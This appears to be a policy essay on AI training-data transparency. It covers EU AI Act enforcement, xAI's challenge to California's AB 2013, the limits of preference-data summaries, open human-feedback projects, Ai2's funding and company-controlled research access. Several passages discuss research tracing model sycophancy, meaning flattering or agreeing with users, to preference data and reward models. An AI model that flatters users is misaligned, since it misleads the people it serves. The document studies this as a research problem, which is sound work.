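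The European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

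One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. These companies must now supply detailed summaries and explain how they follow copyright rules. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. A developer that had published nothing but was in talks with the AI Office would not have received one of these requests, so it is unclear from the number of recipients whether the leading companies have complied since March. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and that civil society groups were pressing for full enforcement.

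### xAI's case against California

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block AB 2013 three days before the law took effect. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, that publishing trade secrets would destroy its property, and that the law is too vague to follow.

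Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the required summaries help the public decide whether to use or rely on a model. He therefore treated them as commercial speech, which has weaker First Amendment protection than most other speech. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in general terms and hadn't shown how its own data differed from its competitors'. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had complied without apparent difficulty, which made xAI's claim harder to believe.

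Their compliance is weak evidence about any stricter law, because they disclosed so little. A rule that required companies to name their datasets or publish their annotators' instructions would give xAI a much stronger trade-secret argument.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One judge also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force. The court's decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

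The court's choice of legal test could matter more than the result for xAI. The company wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling purpose and a rule closely fitted to it. Bernal applied an intermediate test, and California wants one that is even easier to meet. If the appeals court chose strict scrutiny, a future law requiring companies to disclose how they collect preference data would probably be hard to defend.

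### What a summary leaves out

Supporters of AB 2013 often compare it to a food label. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, call it "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". They are advocates in the case, having helped write a brief against xAI. Their best example of harm is the child sexual abuse material that researchers found in a dataset behind an early image generator. But those researchers could search the dataset itself, and nobody outside would have found the material if the dataset's makers had only described it as images from the public web.

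The problem is even clearer with preference data. Suppose a company summarises 260,000 preference pairs by source, size, label type and collection date. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair would leave the summary unchanged, but DPO on the new dataset would train the model in the opposite direction. Blank and colleagues found this effect on Olmo 3's sycophancy when they swapped labels.

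Each pair has two possible labels, so the same prompts and answers could form

$$2^{260{,}000}$$

different datasets, all with the same summary. A researcher who has only the summary can't tell which of them the company used, let alone pick out the pairs that taught the model to flatter and train it again without them.

A slightly different summary could still help with some research. Under AB 2013, developers must say whether they used synthetic data. If they also had to name the models that wrote the answers and those that judged them, outsiders could test those models for sycophancy or political bias and predict what the new model might have picked up. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that such predictions can be fairly accurate. Companies could give this information in a few lines without exposing any user's conversation, although they might not want to admit to using a competitor's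 model.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that a longer list of contents would be enough. He argues that people build datasets by trial and error and then describe the work as if it had followed an orderly plan. A list of contents doesn't record their choices or the reasons for them. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the companies decide which pages to collect. Earlier research suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions.

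Orr's argument applies well to human preference data, which is hard to interpret without the annotators' instructions. Alignment researchers need the data as well as an account of how it was made. Blank and colleagues knew how Ai2 had made Olmo 3's preference pairs, but they still needed the pairs to trace the model's sycophancy.

Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, addressed to a US government advisory panel, likewise treats documentation and direct access to data as separate needs. Its examples of work that requires direct access include research on how models change during training and checks on whether safety measures work. Outsiders without direct access have to study a substitute. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* gives the example of the *Washington Post*, which analysed C4, a public collection of web text, because it couldn't examine ChatGPT's training data.

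### A public pool of human feedback

Researchers could also collect new feedback in public instead of using the companies' data. In *The future of open human feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) look for lessons in open-source software, citizen science and other projects that rely on volunteers. They propose many specialised models, each with its own users, contributing to one general pool.

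For example, nurses could use a model to draft patient notes and mark the drafts that get something wrong. The model's trainers would use those marks to improve it. The feedback, with private details removed, would also go into a shared pool, where anyone could train on it or study it. Because the nurses would get better drafts in return, their reason to keep contributing wouldn't depend on goodwill towards science.

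Some of the necessary tools already exist. ShareLM, a browser extension that Don-Yehiya and colleagues released in 2024, records conversations with open models and lets users rate a whole conversation or, on some sites, a single reply. A banner shows when the extension is recording and has a button to pause it. Conversations stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, so the user can delete any before they reach the server. The team checks each new version of the dataset by hand before releasing it.

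Users can add their age, country and gender, and the extension gives each installation a random ID that links its conversations. A researcher could use these details to study how preferences differ between people, or how one person's preferences change over time. However, DPO needs comparisons between replies, which a thumbs-up on a single reply doesn't provide.

Protecting contributors' privacy can make the data less reliable. ShareLM doesn't ask people to register, so one person could install it several times and look like several people. A company or a political group could use this to fill the dataset with ratings that favour its own views. Requiring a verified account would make that harder, but would also link people's names to conversations they may regret sharing.

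Finding contributors has been the bigger difficulty so far. In a ten-person trial, participants gave the installation an average of 4.8 out of 5, but rated how often they used open models at only 2.7. ShareLM didn't cover closed models, so it missed the assistants that most people use, and the team wrote that it still had few users. Burtenshaw and Leshem Choshen, another author of the 2025 proposal, also belong to a project called FeeL. Its Hugging Face page, *FeeL (Feedback Loop)*, lists a dataset of about 1,220 rows, last updated in July 2025. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic paid for, is about 130 times as large. In May 2026, FeeL's app was showing an error.

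A bigger pool of data would be most useful for studying people and for training open models on recent requests. Researchers couldn't use it to explain why a company's model behaves as it does, because the company trained the model on different data.

### Who pays for fully open models

Fully open models allow the widest range of studies. Most of the tracing and retraining experiments so far have used models from one laboratory, Ai2, so its finances matter to many outside researchers.

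Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014, and his company and later his estate funded it. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created at Allen's request. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reported in March 2026 that the foundation preferred practical uses of AI to expensive model research, and was replacing its annual grant to Ai2 with funding for individual proposals. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the work on Olmo, were leaving for Microsoft.

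In the Taiwanese report *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟*, 陳 writes that the chair of Ai2's board said a nonprofit could hardly compete on charitable money with companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. The interim chief executive promised to honour Ai2's commitments to the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, which support a five-year, $152 million open-model project at the institute.

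On 30 November, Ai2 said that its commitment to making AI research broadly accessible "remains unchanged" and released Olmicro, a set of five open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. It comes with code, training logs and checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can start from any checkpoint and try a different recipe. The next day, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced a 4-billion-parameter research agent with its data and code.

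These models suit academic budgets. Khandelwal and colleagues' estimates suggest that four H100 chips could pre-train a model of about Olmicro's largest size in a month. But the models are much smaller than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and it isn't clear whether Ai2 will train another model of that size. New money has also gone to applied work. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports a grant of about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for climate projections. The grant fits the foundation's preference, though it doesn't show where Ai2's whole budget is going.

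The $152 million project averages about $30 million a year, less than Lambert's guess at what Meta spent on post-training Llama 3.1 alone. But at Lambert's prices, buying as many human comparisons as Olmo 3 has preference pairs would cost roughly 1 to 3 percent of the project's total. If the funders allowed it and a vendor agreed to publication, Ai2 could release a model together with the human judgements that trained it and the instructions the annotators followed, which no open model has.

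Swiss public universities develop Apertus, so it depends on different institutions than Olmo does. Having a second source of fully open models protects researchers if one American foundation changes its mind. It also lets them check whether a result from Olmo holds for a model that other people built from different data.

### The call for an open corpus

In July 2026, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht argued in *Public Intelligence* that the United States should invest heavily in models with open weights, open source code and an "open corpus". He was responding to a letter in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called for American investment in open AI. Most of the technology industry had signed the letter.

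Recht thinks people and computing power are the easier parts. He suggests DeepSeek and Moonshot may have trained their models for under $10 million, but concedes that nobody has precise figures. Such estimates often leave out failed experiments and staff, so a public project should expect to spend more. He proposes that companies share the cost, and expects open competition to make training cheaper, as it did for image recognition in the 2010s.

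The text is the hardest part to share. AI companies say that training on copyrighted books and web pages is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Recht argues that if they may use this material, everyone else should have access to it on the same terms. A reader objected in the comments that fair use was designed for a different time, and that open projects need proper licences that respect creators. Recht also says that his plan requires new thinking about what society owes the people who made the work.

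An open corpus would mostly help with questions about pre-training. Researchers could search it for test questions, count how often a fact appears, or remove a subject and retrain a model. They would learn less about GPT or Claude, even if those models drew on the same material, because each company also filters its text and decides how much of each source to use. The corpus would contain few preference pairs or annotator instructions, and copyright isn't the main reason companies withhold those. It would also need limits. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, withheld the hazardous biology text they had filtered out.

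### Access on a company's terms

Only the companies that develop the strongest models can give outsiders access to those models' data and checkpoints. At present, these companies mostly decide who gets access, and those people can usually see a model but not its training data.

In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about its Mythos model without agreeing to similar access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, and selected technology and security companies could use it. If a regulator for 27 countries has to negotiate for access, a university group has little chance of getting it on its own. The AI Office has since gained the power to evaluate models itself, but that doesn't give other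 researchers a way to repeat its tests.

Free credit for the ordinary interface would let a researcher send more prompts, but access to a reward model would reveal more about the training. In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, published in Interconnects, Lambert called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query theirs. Suppose a researcher submits a thousand pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and the agreeable answer scores 0.8 higher on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable answer would win about 69 percent of the time. Without seeing anyone's conversations, the researcher would learn that this stage of training rewarded agreeing with the user, though not why. A company might refuse access because a competitor could use the scores to label its own data.

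Anyone can download a one-off data release, such as HH-RLHF or OpenAI's early comparisons, and repeat a study that uses it. Researchers were still training on HH-RLHF four years after its release. But the annotators who made HH-RLHF were talking to a closed model, so outsiders can test how the data affects their own models but not how it changed Anthropic's. To let outsiders study that change in a retired model, a company would have to release the model's preference data and its checkpoints from before and after preference training.

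Some experts get access by joining a company. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies in 2026, and suggests that access may attract them even more than the salaries. They may learn a great deal, but they are no longer outsiders, and their former colleagues can't check what they find.

A company could also run an outsider's experiment without handing over any data. The researcher would write the test and a rule for selecting suspicious preference pairs. The company would remove those pairs, retrain a small model from the same family, and return its scores with those of a second model, retrained after removing the same number of pairs at random. This would make a removal study possible on private data, which a summary cannot do. Neither AB 2013 nor the European summary rule requires a company to cooperate. The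 researcher would have to trust that the company had followed the instructions, unless an independent auditor could inspect the data and repeat the run.
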